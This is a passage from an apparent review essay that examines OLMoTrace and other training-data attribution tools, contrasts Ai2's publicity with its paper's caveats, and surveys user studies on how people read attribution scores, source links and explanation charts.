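The documents at the top of the panel are often only loosely related to the answer. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate their relevance from 0 to 3 for the same 98 conversations. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 37 percent of the first documents scored 0 or 1, meaning they covered a different or broader topic, or gave too little information to tell. GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's ratings of an earlier version of the tool (rank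 correlation 0.73). But the researchers also used GPT-4o's ratings of these conversations to adjust the tool's settings, so new conversations might score somewhat lower.

The ratings consider only a passage's topic. In the researchers' example, the question is about the symptoms of breast cancer, and a passage about a symptom specific to breast cancer scores 3. Under these rules, it would score 3 even if it contradicted the chatbot's answer.

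### The paper's warning and its fact-checking example

In a short section on limitations, Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as "supporting evidence or citations" for it. Yet the first use they suggest is fact-checking. In their example, OLMo answers that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, dates from the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. The user can then open a document, follow the link to the original webpage and judge whether to believe it.

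The example and the warning are compatible if the match only shows the user where to look. Any evidence that the statement is true then comes from the reliability of the webpage, and the user could have learned as much by finding the page with an ordinary search engine. In the announcement, Liu tells visitors that they can gain confidence in a statement if they "personally verify" that the documents come from trusted sources. Someone who skips this step knows only that the sentence was in the training data, which also contain false sentences.

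The number of documents can mislead too. The announcement reports that ten training documents contain one highlighted sentence. Ten is the most the tool retrieves for any match, so the real number could be much higher. The ten documents also may not be independent sources. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in the pretraining data. If one website's mistake spread to nine others, a visitor who counted the documents would see ten apparent confirmations of it.

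The paper is less strict about causation elsewhere than in its warning. When Liu and colleagues compare their approach with influence functions, they say it relies on the heuristic that training examples with overlapping wording "are likely to be influential". Stable Attribution's makers relied on a stronger version of the same assumption.

### How Ai2 and the press described the tool

Ai2's press release omits the warning. Its headline includes the phrase "First-Ever Look Inside an LLM", and it states that users can "verify the sources behind key model outputs". Jiacheng Liu, the lead researcher, says in the release that anyone using Ai2's models can ensure that "the data supporting their outputs is trustworthy and verifiable". That treats the matches as supporting evidence, although Liu is first author of the paper that warns against doing so.

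Ai2 kept using the stronger description in later publicity. *Olmo 3*, its announcement of the newer models, offers "full traceability back to training data", and a December newsletter (Ai2, 2025) described the tool as tracing outputs "back to their source".

Staff were more divided when they spoke to reporters. According to The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*, Liu said the tool was just showing "some associations", some of which might deserve further inspection. Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer, said it showed "what is the source of that model's response". Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior director of research at Ai2, took a position between the two, telling the technology news site GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

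Some coverage went further than any of them. VentureBeat, another technology news site, wrote that users could see "exactly where and how the model learned the information". The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* told readers they could determine whether a response came from memorised knowledge, creative combinations or "pure hallucination".

According to HKUST Library's guide, OLMoTrace reveals potential hallucinations by flagging outputs without verbatim matches. But the tool flags matches and discards most of those it finds, so a sentence without a highlight may well occur in the training data. A true statement can also lack a match because no document words it the same way. The guide's own example contradicts its description, since it is a false date that Ai2 explained by finding a match for it.

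Visitors who have read neither the paper nor the news have only the website to go on. The software developer Simon Willison published a screenshot of it in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (November 2025). In the screenshot, the panel describes its contents as training documents "that have exact text matches with the model response". This description is accurate and much more modest than the publicity, but it doesn't mention influence or evidence, so visitors have to work out for themselves that an exact match establishes neither. *Major AI transparency breakthrough*, an article from the day of the launch, gives the more practical caution that the documents may help readers check simple facts but probably not a poem or a piece of code.

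### The case for exact matches

The best argument for OLMoTrace is that anyone can check its matches by opening a document and seeing the words there. The matches don't depend on an approximation of the Hessian, a damping constant or a random seed. The software also searches everything the model trained on, including the examples used to teach it to follow instructions. If the publisher's programmer found a long passage from one of the publisher's articles in the panel, that would show the passage was in the training data, which none of the rankings from the attribution libraries could show.

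A panel that ranked documents by influence might well be worse. Liu and colleagues rejected influence functions because they need too much computation for trillions of tokens. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) has since used the Bergson library to compute TrackStar scores for Olmo 3 7B on part of its pretraining data. The scores of single documents were too noisy to show which parts of the data supported which abilities, so Riedl added them up within 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. Unlearning high-scoring topics, such as literature for a test of social reasoning, lowered the model's performance on the matching test more than random comparisons did. The categories were useful for studying the model, but a visitor to the Playground wants to know about one answer and a few documents, and the scores are noisiest at that level.

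Ai2 has also used matches to find a real problem. According to Liu's announcement, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the same date in examples from a later stage of training. Ai2 then removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from that stage for the 32-billion-parameter model. The match was good evidence because the model would have been unlikely to produce such a specific false date by chance. Even so, Liu writes only that the model "may have learned" the date from these examples. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without them and ask for its cutoff again.

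### When a match or its absence means little

The evidence is weaker when the words would be in the data anyway. GeekWire reports that Ai2's researchers looked up 36 + 59, a sum the AI company Anthropic had used to study how its Claude models do arithmetic. Anthropic had traced the answer to complex processes inside the model, but Ai2 found the sum with its answer, 95, several times in its own training data. Because many developers use similar data, GeekWire considered it possible, "or maybe even probable", that Claude had just repeated an answer from its training data.

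But there are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and trillions of tokens probably contain nearly all of them. OLMoTrace would find a match whether a model had memorised the sum or worked it out. To tell which, researchers would have to test the model on sums that are not in its training data, probably with much longer numbers. In the announcement, Liu draws a similar conclusion from a harder problem, in which OLMo calculated how many ways there are to choose four things from ten. The entire expression appears several times in the training data, so Liu writes that the model "could have easily learned it through memorization". That is reasonable, but the match alone can't confirm it.

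A missing match does not prove that a model produced something new. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as part of the training data if it shares even one sequence of a chosen length with that data. As the title indicates, a model may still complete a text word for word when the text shares no such sequence. OLMoTrace would also miss a document that taught the model a fact in different words or in another language.

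Matches may also be rarest where an explanation would be most useful. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace's settings to a model's moral reasoning in several languages. Few of the model's words matched the training data in any language, and most matches were in the reasoning around a judgement, with few in the final decision. Someone who wanted to know why the model had called an action wrong would mostly see where its explanatory phrases occur in the training data. The paper also suggests that the model draws on training evidence through pathways that differ by language. Text matches alone can't establish this, because they don't show what the model drew on.

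### What users noticed

Willison tested the tool by asking Olmo 3 to write a conference biography of him. The model falsely wrote that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. None of the documents in the panel related to him, so they didn't help explain these mistakes. One matched phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a text about somebody else. The tool's measure of rarity favours phrases like this, with eight mostly ordinary words in a row. When The AI Economy's reporter asked about Microsoft's 50th anniversary, one highlighted phrase similarly led to a document involving the Soviet Union.

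Programmers on the discussion forum Hacker News also tried the tool after the release of Olmo 3. One asked the model to recommend a programming language for a web application. Some of the documents the tool returned were about the languages in question, but others only shared a phrase with the answer, such as "Steeper learning curve". The user tried to check the answer's claims against the documents, found it impossible and compared the tool to linking every word to its dictionary entry. Another user found unrelated texts that shared up to six consecutive words with the answer, and called Ai2's presentation of the tool dishonest.

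In the discussion, one Ai2 researcher agreed that the tool did not verify answers, and said that a system that searched for sources after the answer was written would do this much better. Another said the tool was meant to show that the training data influences fragments of a response, not to attribute the whole response to one document. For example, language models tend to tell the same joke when asked for one, and OLMoTrace can find the documents that contain it. The first critic later admitted being too dismissive. The second researcher's claim is still stronger than the paper's, because a match shows that a fragment occurs in the training data but not whether it influenced the answer.

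These are anecdotes from a few technically minded people who chose to comment, but they show that some users notice the tool's limits without help, at least when the documents are plainly irrelevant. It would be much harder to notice that a document on the right topic had no effect on the answer. But one person in the discussion welcomed the release as the beginning of AI with fully traceable steps of inference, which OLMoTrace does not offer.

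There appears to be no published user study of OLMoTrace. The closest study is probably *PaperTrail* (2026), which tested an interface that breaks a language model's answers about scholarly papers into claims and links them to evidence. The 26 participants, all researchers, used both this interface and a plainer one for a writing task. They reported less trust in the language model when they used PaperTrail, a medium-sized and statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). But they did not rely on the model significantly less, and their confidence hardly changed.

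The researchers suggest that learning the new interface may have left participants less time to edit their text. They also think the interface may have raised trust among people who valued its checking features and lowered it among those put off by the errors. The study had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

The drop in trust may not occur with OLMoTrace. PaperTrail compares claims with evidence, so its users can notice when an answer has little support. OLMoTrace highlights only the phrases it has found in the training data, so a false answer full of common phrases can look as well documented as a true one.

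## Studies of people shown influential training examples

PaperTrail's users saw evidence for an answer, not training examples that might have shaped it. Very few researchers have shown people influential training examples and recorded their responses. Those who did mostly measured trust in the model rather than trust in the attribution scores, and none asked participants what a score meant.

### Trust in predictions about water pipes

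In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues asked 22 people to imagine managing a water company's pipes. The participants, mostly researchers or students, had an average age of 30. In each task, the researchers told the participant that a model predicted a pipe would fail next year, and that the model's accuracy was either 90 or 55 percent. The participant looked at a chart of pipes from the training data, decided whether to replace the pipe, and rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

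The researchers had ranked the training pipes with influence functions. The chart had four versions, which showed the ten highest-ranked pipes, the ten lowest-ranked, both sets, or, as a control, no training pipes. Each pipe appeared as a line connecting its values for size, length, age, number of past failures and whether it had failed in the year in question. Thicker lines meant higher influence. Every participant saw each version twice at each of the two levels of accuracy.

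With the 90 percent model, participants trusted predictions significantly more when they saw the top ten pipes than when they saw none (p < 0.001). Trust was also higher with the top ten than with the bottom ten, and higher with both sets than with none. With the 55 percent model, the charts made no significant difference. A short companion paper, *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019), reports the same finding, but it appears to describe the same experiment rather than a replication.

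The size of the charts' effect on trust is hard to judge because the researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Someone who only answered 6 or 7 would show the same change, from 0 to 1, as someone who went from 1 to 9. Rescaling does make it easier to compare people who use the scale differently.

Zhou and colleagues set out to "boost user trust" and counted higher ratings as a success. Their analysis did not cover whether participants made the right decision about each pipe, so it doesn't show whether the extra trust was justified. More trust in a 90 percent accurate model could well be reasonable. The charts did not significantly raise trust in the poor model, which is somewhat reassuring, although 22 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But these participants knew how accurate the model was, while the illustrator looking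 at Stable Attribution's results had no such figure.

The experiment also can't show that influence raised trust. The researchers describe the most influential pipes as the most similar ones, which treats two of the four questions about attribution as one. A participant who saw ten similar pipes that had all failed would have a good reason to expect another failure, whether or not those pipes had affected the model. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed another chart with pipes chosen only for their similarity.

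The bottom ten are also hard to interpret. The paper's formula gives scores that can be positive or negative. Unless the researchers ignored the signs when ranking, the pipes at both ends would be highly influential but push the prediction in opposite directions, and the pipes that made no difference would be in the middle.

The researchers also recorded skin conductance and blood flow, hoping to detect trust without asking about it. Some signals changed with the charts but did not follow the ratings closely. One measure of blood flow was significantly lower when participants saw both sets of pipes than when they saw only the top ten, but the researchers report no significant difference in trust between those two versions.

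### Whether the examples expose a bad model

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came close to testing trust the way Jacovi and Miller's account suggests, by secretly making a system worse. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Another 52 had no familiarity with machine learning.

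Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers were sound. Others had learned to rely on an irrelevant cue that the researchers had planted in the training pictures, such as a text tag. The researchers warned one group of participants that such cues might exist and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw training images ranked by influence functions, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

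| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw influential images gave significantly lower ratings than the control group, but they marked down the sound model as much as the defective one. Even a warning didn't help them tell the two apart. These lower ratings contrast with Zhou's result, in which influential examples raised trust, so training examples don't always make people more confident. The tasks differed in many ways, including that Zhou's participants knew the model's accuracy, and nobody has tested which difference mattered.

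Adebayo and colleagues also explain why the images helped so little. To catch a model that relies on a tag, someone has to choose a test picture with the tag in it and then notice that the top-ranked training images have tags too. In tests on X-ray classifiers, the researchers' measure could not distinguish the rankings of sound and defective models when the test pictures had no tag. In the same tests, the share of top-ranked training images that belonged to the correct category was higher for the defective models. A user who took matching categories as a good sign would have preferred the wrong model, and the researchers warn that this share might give "illusory confidence".

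The influence scores came from a simpler proxy model, so better scores might have produced better judgements. The published medians also combine ratings from experts and beginners. Most importantly, participants judged the model, not the scores. Someone could give a defective classifier a 3 whether they understood what an influence score means or believed that the classifier had copied its answer from the top image.

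Training examples can help people under other conditions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a study in which 26 people made decisions from text or tables of data with an AI's advice. Some explanations given with each piece of advice showed two similar training examples, the model's predictions for them and the correct answers. These examples reduced overreliance, and people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone.

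The correct answers probably matter because if a model got both of the similar cases wrong, anyone can see that its new prediction is doubtful. But the examples were chosen for their similarity, and their usefulness didn't depend on whether they had influenced the model. A list of articles with attribution scores gives the publisher's lawyer nothing comparable to check.

### What practitioners expected from training examples

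In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) looked into who might use attribution and why. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as health care and employment. Six developed models and four were end-users, including a doctor and two people in human resources who used chatbots. None had heard of training data attribution, so the interviewers had to explain it.

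The end-users mainly struggled to know when to trust a system. One could not judge a chatbot's answer about an unfamiliar topic, explaining, "I don't know everything regarding this topic." When the interviewers asked what training examples might be useful, the chatbot users wanted ones that gave more information about their request or helped them ask better questions. The doctor wanted cases similar to the patient's, to help decide how much to trust the model.

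The interviewees' wishes for more information about a request or for a similar patient are sensible, but they call for measures of support and similarity, which an influence score does not provide. A chatbot user who expected further reading and received a list ranked by influence could easily mistake an influential text for a relevant one. The interviews make this mistake plausible, but they can't show that anyone would make it, because no interviewee saw such a list.

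The developers spent much of their time cleaning data and thought of training examples mainly as possible causes of errors. One wanted to find mislabelled examples, others unusual ones, and others examples that were especially easy or hard for the model to classify. One doubted that any single example would be informative in a large dataset and preferred to look at whole collections. This view is close to what the retraining experiments suggest, although the developer had not heard of them.

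Two developers also used explanations to present their models to others in the business, which they said worked only if the model performed well. One found explanations useful for getting customers to accept a model. An explanation used this way is partly a sales tool, and customers are even less able than developers to check it.

Time was another constraint. The doctor was curious about training data but called looking at it a luxury, and said going back and forth with a system was "absolutely unrealistic". Someone this busy would probably look at the first few examples and move on without reading the tool's explanation of what its scores mean.

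In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same ten interviews and added a survey. They concluded that attribution suits people who build models better than people who use them, so they surveyed only developers. That was reasonable for a study of needs, but it excluded end-users, who are more likely to misread a score, from the larger study.

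The 31 survey participants imagined working for a company with a faulty model. The model identified birds in one scenario and judged credit applications in the other. In each scenario, participants saw a mistake the model had made and chose what a debugging tool should show them. They could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight. They also chose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

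Nobody chose a single example, so none of the choices matched the standard definition of attribution, which is the change in loss after removing one example. Ten examples, the maximum, accounted for 64 percent of the choices. Participants had no statistically significant preference for what to do with the examples. Of their choices, 39 percent were to give examples more weight, 38 percent to remove them and 23 percent to change their labels. Participants mostly based their choices on what they already suspected. For instance, someone who thought the training pictures of a bird were too alike would want to add more varied ones.

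Participants also disagreed about what makes a score reliable. Some believed that a group had to be large enough to give reliable scores, while others preferred a small group because changing too much data might change how the model reasoned. Both views have some merit, although ten examples offer far less protection against errors than the thousands of passages in Zhang and colleagues' filtering test. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most. This approach makes sense for fixing a model, but not for finding proof that a model used someone's work.

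Both of Nguyen's studies were small. The researchers recruited interviewees from their own network and many survey participants through contacts or social media. Even a much larger study of this kind would show only what people want from training examples. Measuring misreading requires giving people a score whose correct interpretation is known and recording what they conclude from it.

### How a reader fills the gaps

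*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) analyses what a reader might conclude from an explanation, drawing on research into how people explain each other's actions. If a man robs a bank to pay for treatment, people usually want to know about the illness that made him need the money, his belief that he needed it, and what would have happened otherwise. They may also count a faulty alarm as part of the explanation, since it helped the robbery succeed, even though it didn't affect his reasons.

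The researchers argue that people bring the same expectations to AI and fill in what an explanation omits. An influential training example gives a possible cause of the model's output but doesn't show what the model learned from the example, so readers have to infer that themselves.

In one illustration, a model classifies animals in photographs as carnivores or non-carnivores. It labels a cat a carnivore, and the attribution method identifies a training photograph of a tiger as the influence. A reader would look for what the two animals share. The model may have learned that members of the cat family eat meat, or it may have learned to associate stripes with carnivores.

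The model then wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore, and the method returns the same tiger. Now the reader is likely to look for a difference that explains why the model treats the lion as a non-carnivore when the tiger is a carnivore, and an obvious one is that the lion has no stripes. The explanation is the same in both cases, but the reader has used it first as a resemblance and then as a contrast.

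Seeing both cases does rule something out, because a model that recognised the cat family should have got the lion right. But it doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the cat and the tiger were both photographed on grass and the lion on sand. The background would then explain the results as well as the stripes do, and the reader would need another picture to choose between them:

| What the reader thinks the model uses | Cat called a carnivore | Lion called a non-carnivore | Prediction for a tiger on sand |
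|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the cat family | Fits | Does not fit | Carnivore |
| Stripes | Fits | Fits | Carnivore |
| Grass in the background | Fits | Fits | Non-carnivore |

The sign of the score would help a little, because a reader who knew the tool's sign convention could tell whether the tiger had pushed the model towards calling the lion a non-carnivore or away from it. But the sign would not identify which feature was responsible. A neural network may use a feature that people have no word for, in which case every guess in the table would be wrong.

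Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives the reader a picture of the model that later observations do not contradict. A reader who thinks the model relies on stripes will sooner or later see it get a striped animal wrong and be corrected, but only if they keep seeing new cases. The publisher's lawyer has only one answer from the model and one list of articles. If the lawyer assumes that the model copied the top article, nothing else on the list will contradict this.

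The tiger example is a prediction about readers. The researchers reasoned about a "fictional explainee" and did not show the photographs to anyone. They also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the method had correctly identified the tiger. Real readers might notice the gap and leave it open, as the person who wrote the forum post about Stable Attribution did, or the second case might confuse them and they might stop believing the explanations. The researchers identified where misunderstandings could arise, but how often they do is unknown.

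### The test that is still missing

Newer work has not filled this gap. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) propose that creators, users, publishers, platforms and AI companies negotiate what attribution is for in each kind of use, such as fact-checking or help with creative writing. They point out that a blanket licence might pay writers without tracing individual outputs, but that a writer who wants recognition needs to be named. Such negotiation would help decide which question a tool should answer. But they use "human-centric" to describe the goal of attribution, not methods for studying users, and they did not test readers.

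Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution's "distinctive utility is explanation", since other methods may be better for choosing a model's next training data. They have in mind the researchers who make pretraining decisions, who can test an explanation by training another model.

No published study appears to have tested whether lay readers understand attribution scores computed on a downloaded model. The direct evidence comes from Zhou's 22 participants, those of Adebayo's 200 who saw influential images, and Nguyen's interviews and survey. The two experiments measured opinions of a model or its predictions, and they used models that classify pipes or pictures, not the generated text and images that the public is most likely to want traced. The claim that non-experts mistake a score for proof of where an output came from therefore rests on the limits of the scores, how people have described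 tools such as Stable Attribution, and experiments on other kinds of explanation.

A proper test would need documents that researchers know were or were not in the model's training data. They could take a small open-weight model with public training data, fine-tune it on some news articles, and keep other articles on the same subjects out of its training. Retraining without particular articles would show which ones had changed the answers. Non-expert participants would then see ranked lists from an ordinary attribution library. Some lists would contain only articles left out of training, as a negative control.

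A high rate of correct answers can be misleading if a study uses only articles the model trained on. Suppose readers say that the model trained on an article 70 percent of the time when it did and 60 percent of the time when it didn't. That study would report that readers were right 70 percent of the time, even though they would say yes to most articles either way and the scores would do little to help them tell the difference.

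The researchers would also have to show one group random scores on the same page, to see whether confidence fell, and show a third group a ranking by similarity. If the third group were the most confident, readers would probably be judging the articles by resemblance and ignoring the scores.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes trust that people report in questionnaires from trust that researchers observe in their behaviour, usually by counting how often people agree with a model. Some studies rely on a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". A single rating would not be enough for attribution, because someone could be right that the model trained on an article but wrong about whether the article changed the answer, whether it supports the answer and whether the model copied it. Participants would need to answer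 these four questions separately.

Participants should also have to act on the scores. For example, they might receive a small payment and decide whether to spend part of it on pursuing a claim against the model's developer, losing money if they pursued a bad claim or dropped a good one. Records from a real tool could not replace such an experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines conversations between people and language models, notes that such records show what users say next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A visitor who clicks on a training document and then leaves the site might have been convinced by it or might have given up.

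The test would need many more people than most of these studies had. If 50 percent of readers with random scores wrongly concluded that the model had copied an article, and 65 percent of readers with real scores did, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. They would need fewer if each person judged several lists, as Zhou's participants did with the charts. But people would learn from one list to the next, and most users of a real tool would probably see only one.

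## What experiments on other explanations suggest

The direct test is still missing, but researchers have tested things that resemble parts of an attribution result. The list that the publisher's programmer sent to the lawyer points to documents, as a chatbot's source links do, and has a number beside each one. The lawyer will probably take the list as an explanation of what the model did. Experiments on links, numbers and explanations can therefore show which mistakes are likely, although each differs from attribution in important ways.

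Most of these experiments asked people how much they trusted something, but few counted how often people accepted wrong answers. Higher trust is a problem only if people also trust wrong answers more.

### Source links

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as numbers in brackets. Hovering over a number revealed a web address. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the software took the addresses at random from other people's questions.

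Even the valid citations played no part in producing the answers. The software searched Google for pages that matched each finished answer and cited the top results. OLMoTrace also looks for matching documents only after the model has answered.

Answers without citations had an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. The researchers conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for demographics, they found that citations added 0.394 points to the rating, and that using random citations reduced this gain by 0.268. Answers with random citations were therefore rated only 0.126 points higher than answers with none. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so a difference this small could easily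 be due to chance. The only direct comparison was between answers without citations and answers whose random citations participants had checked. The checked answers were rated slightly lower, at 7.55, but the difference was not significant.

The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. Some people rate everything highly, so ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten from different people. If differences between people made up 30 percent of the variation, for example, the true standard errors would be nearly twice as large. The benefit of valid citations would still be significant, but the penalty for random ones would not.

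Some of the difference between the two groups was probably due to chance, because a random citation looked exactly like a valid one until the participant moved the mouse over it, which happened for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Checking a random citation also did not noticeably lower participants' trust in later answers.

The experiment gives better evidence of how rarely people check citations. More than half of the participants who saw citations never hovered over one, even though hovering took much less effort than opening a page and reading it.

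Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment. They showed 4,927 US adults nine of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but one group also saw clickable links. The links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, less than a tenth of the usual spread in the ratings. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the group assignments in the data, a difference this large appeared about 3 percent of the time.

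In seven of the nine answers, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a bad one, which was broken or invalid in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Overall, a bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not significant. People shown links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but those whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust it significantly less.

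The irrelevant pages are the better comparison for attribution, because scoring the wrong collection produces a list of real documents unrelated to the output. But the estimate for these pages is imprecise. It is consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.14 points to a rise of 0.12, so an irrelevant link might have cancelled the whole benefit of having links. The researchers also replaced only one link per answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

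The best evidence of misplaced trust came about by accident. Google's answer about policies to fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article about deflation. People trusted this wrong answer significantly more when it came with a link that could have exposed the mistake. With nine topics tested, one such result could be chance.

Both experiments measured how much people trusted an answer, but the publisher's lawyer wants to know whether an article influenced an answer. The results apply most directly to OLMoTrace, because its panel of documents could make an answer seem more reliable, as links can. For the programmer's ranked list, the results mainly suggest that many readers would not open the articles.

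### Numbers without an obvious meaning

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) studied how people react to numbers they can't interpret. It compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons in plain English, one only announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

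The numbers were Q-values, the software's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The robot always made the move with the highest value. Q-values show which move the software rated highest but not why. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers were or which moves they belonged to.

Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities. The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they ranked it more intelligent (p = 0.011). The online workers preferred the announcing robot on every quality except intelligence, for which they had no significant preference. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about twice the workers' odds.

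The participants' comments suggest two reasons for their misplaced trust. One student wrote that the mathematics had "an aura of intelligence", and others expected to use the numbers for debugging even though they did not understand them. One online worker could not understand the output and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent".

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Participants had to rank the robots, so a slight preference looked the same as a strong one. They also made no decisions based on the numbers. The two groups' intelligence rankings for the robot with numbers did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), so the claim that AI training increases faith in numbers rests partly on the comments.

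Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall. Its sentences came from a language system designed to produce what a person might say in the same situation, so they reflected the robot's real calculations less closely than the numbers did. An attribution tool that added a fluent sentence about why an article mattered might win more trust than one that showed only a score, even if the sentence had no better basis than the score.

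### Data scientists and importance scores

Professional model builders can also misread scores. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists using two tools. One, SHAP, is closely related to training data attribution. It uses the Shapley value to divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, such as a person's age and education, whereas training data attribution divides it among training examples. The other displays generalised additive models (GAMs), which are simple enough to chart each input's contribution separately.

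The researchers first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people had high incomes. The researchers had planted six problems in the data or the task. For one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. One participant saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

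On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, a problem they could see without a chart. Four of the problems involved the relationship between income and one of the inputs, which the charts displayed, but participants noticed these in only 11 of 44 chances. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The researchers did not test anyone without a tool, so they could not determine whether the charts helped or distracted participants.

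Of these experiments, a survey of 197 data scientists came closest to asking what an attribution score means. Participants had access to a tutorial and had to describe the axes of the charts they had seen. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6 percent accurately described the score axis, compared with 1.9 percent for the two other kinds of chart. About half did not understand the charts at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data.

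The researchers also rearranged the names of the inputs for about half of the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This resembles the test that follows from Jacovi and Miller's account of trust. Participants' confidence in the model fell significantly, but their confidence in the explanations did not. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the model. If readers of attribution scores do the same, someone who gets an absurd list of training documents may conclude that the model is faulty when the scores are wrong.

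Lower confidence in the model did not change participants' decisions much. They were about as willing to deploy it whether or not the researchers had rearranged the names, and about two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably.

Some data scientists trusted the tools because they were publicly available. One reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right". Attribution libraries are also free and public, so a programmer could easily draw the same conclusion about them.

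### Whether "non-expert" is the right line

The evidence that expertise protects people from misreading scores is mixed, so warnings may be needed for experts as well as the general public. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, data scientists with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and had less confidence in the explanations and the model. But the correlations between experience and confidence were only −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model, so experience accounted for about 3 and 7 percent of the variation in confidence. One participant with two months' experience worried about the odd pattern in the ages, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in charts with rearranged names.

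The students in Ehsan and colleagues' experiment had recently taken exams on the kind of algorithm that controlled the robots, and they were more attracted to the numbers than people who knew nothing about AI. By contrast, links in Li and Aral's experiment raised trust more among people without a college degree and people outside technology jobs. Perhaps numbers seem more meaningful after a first course in AI, and people learn to doubt them after years of practice, but none of these studies followed the same people as they gained experience.

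Treating all AI professionals as experts would therefore overlook many people who misread scores. The data scientists who could not describe SHAP's scores count as non-experts, because expertise here means knowing how the method works.

People have some idea of how well they read these charts. In the survey, data scientists who felt more confident in their understanding of the charts also read them more accurately (r = 0.49). But the accuracy questions mainly tested reading, such as identifying the third most important input. Someone could answer them correctly without knowing what the importance score measured, just as the lawyer could name the third article on the list.

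### Less stated trust, more accepted mistakes

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured both people's stated trust and their behaviour. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's predictions on the screen. The researchers had told them that the second set contained different but very similar tweets.

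The classifiers were right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw four highlighted words. These were either the words that most affected the classifier's verdict (the faithful version) or words picked at random. To check the difference, the researchers gave the most accurate classifier only the highlighted words. Its verdict stayed the same for 98 percent of tweets with the faithful words and 74 percent with the random ones.

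Pairing each of three classifiers with each of three kinds of display gave nine groups. The last column of the table shows how often participants switched to the wrong label after they had labelled a tweet correctly and the classifier then got it wrong.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
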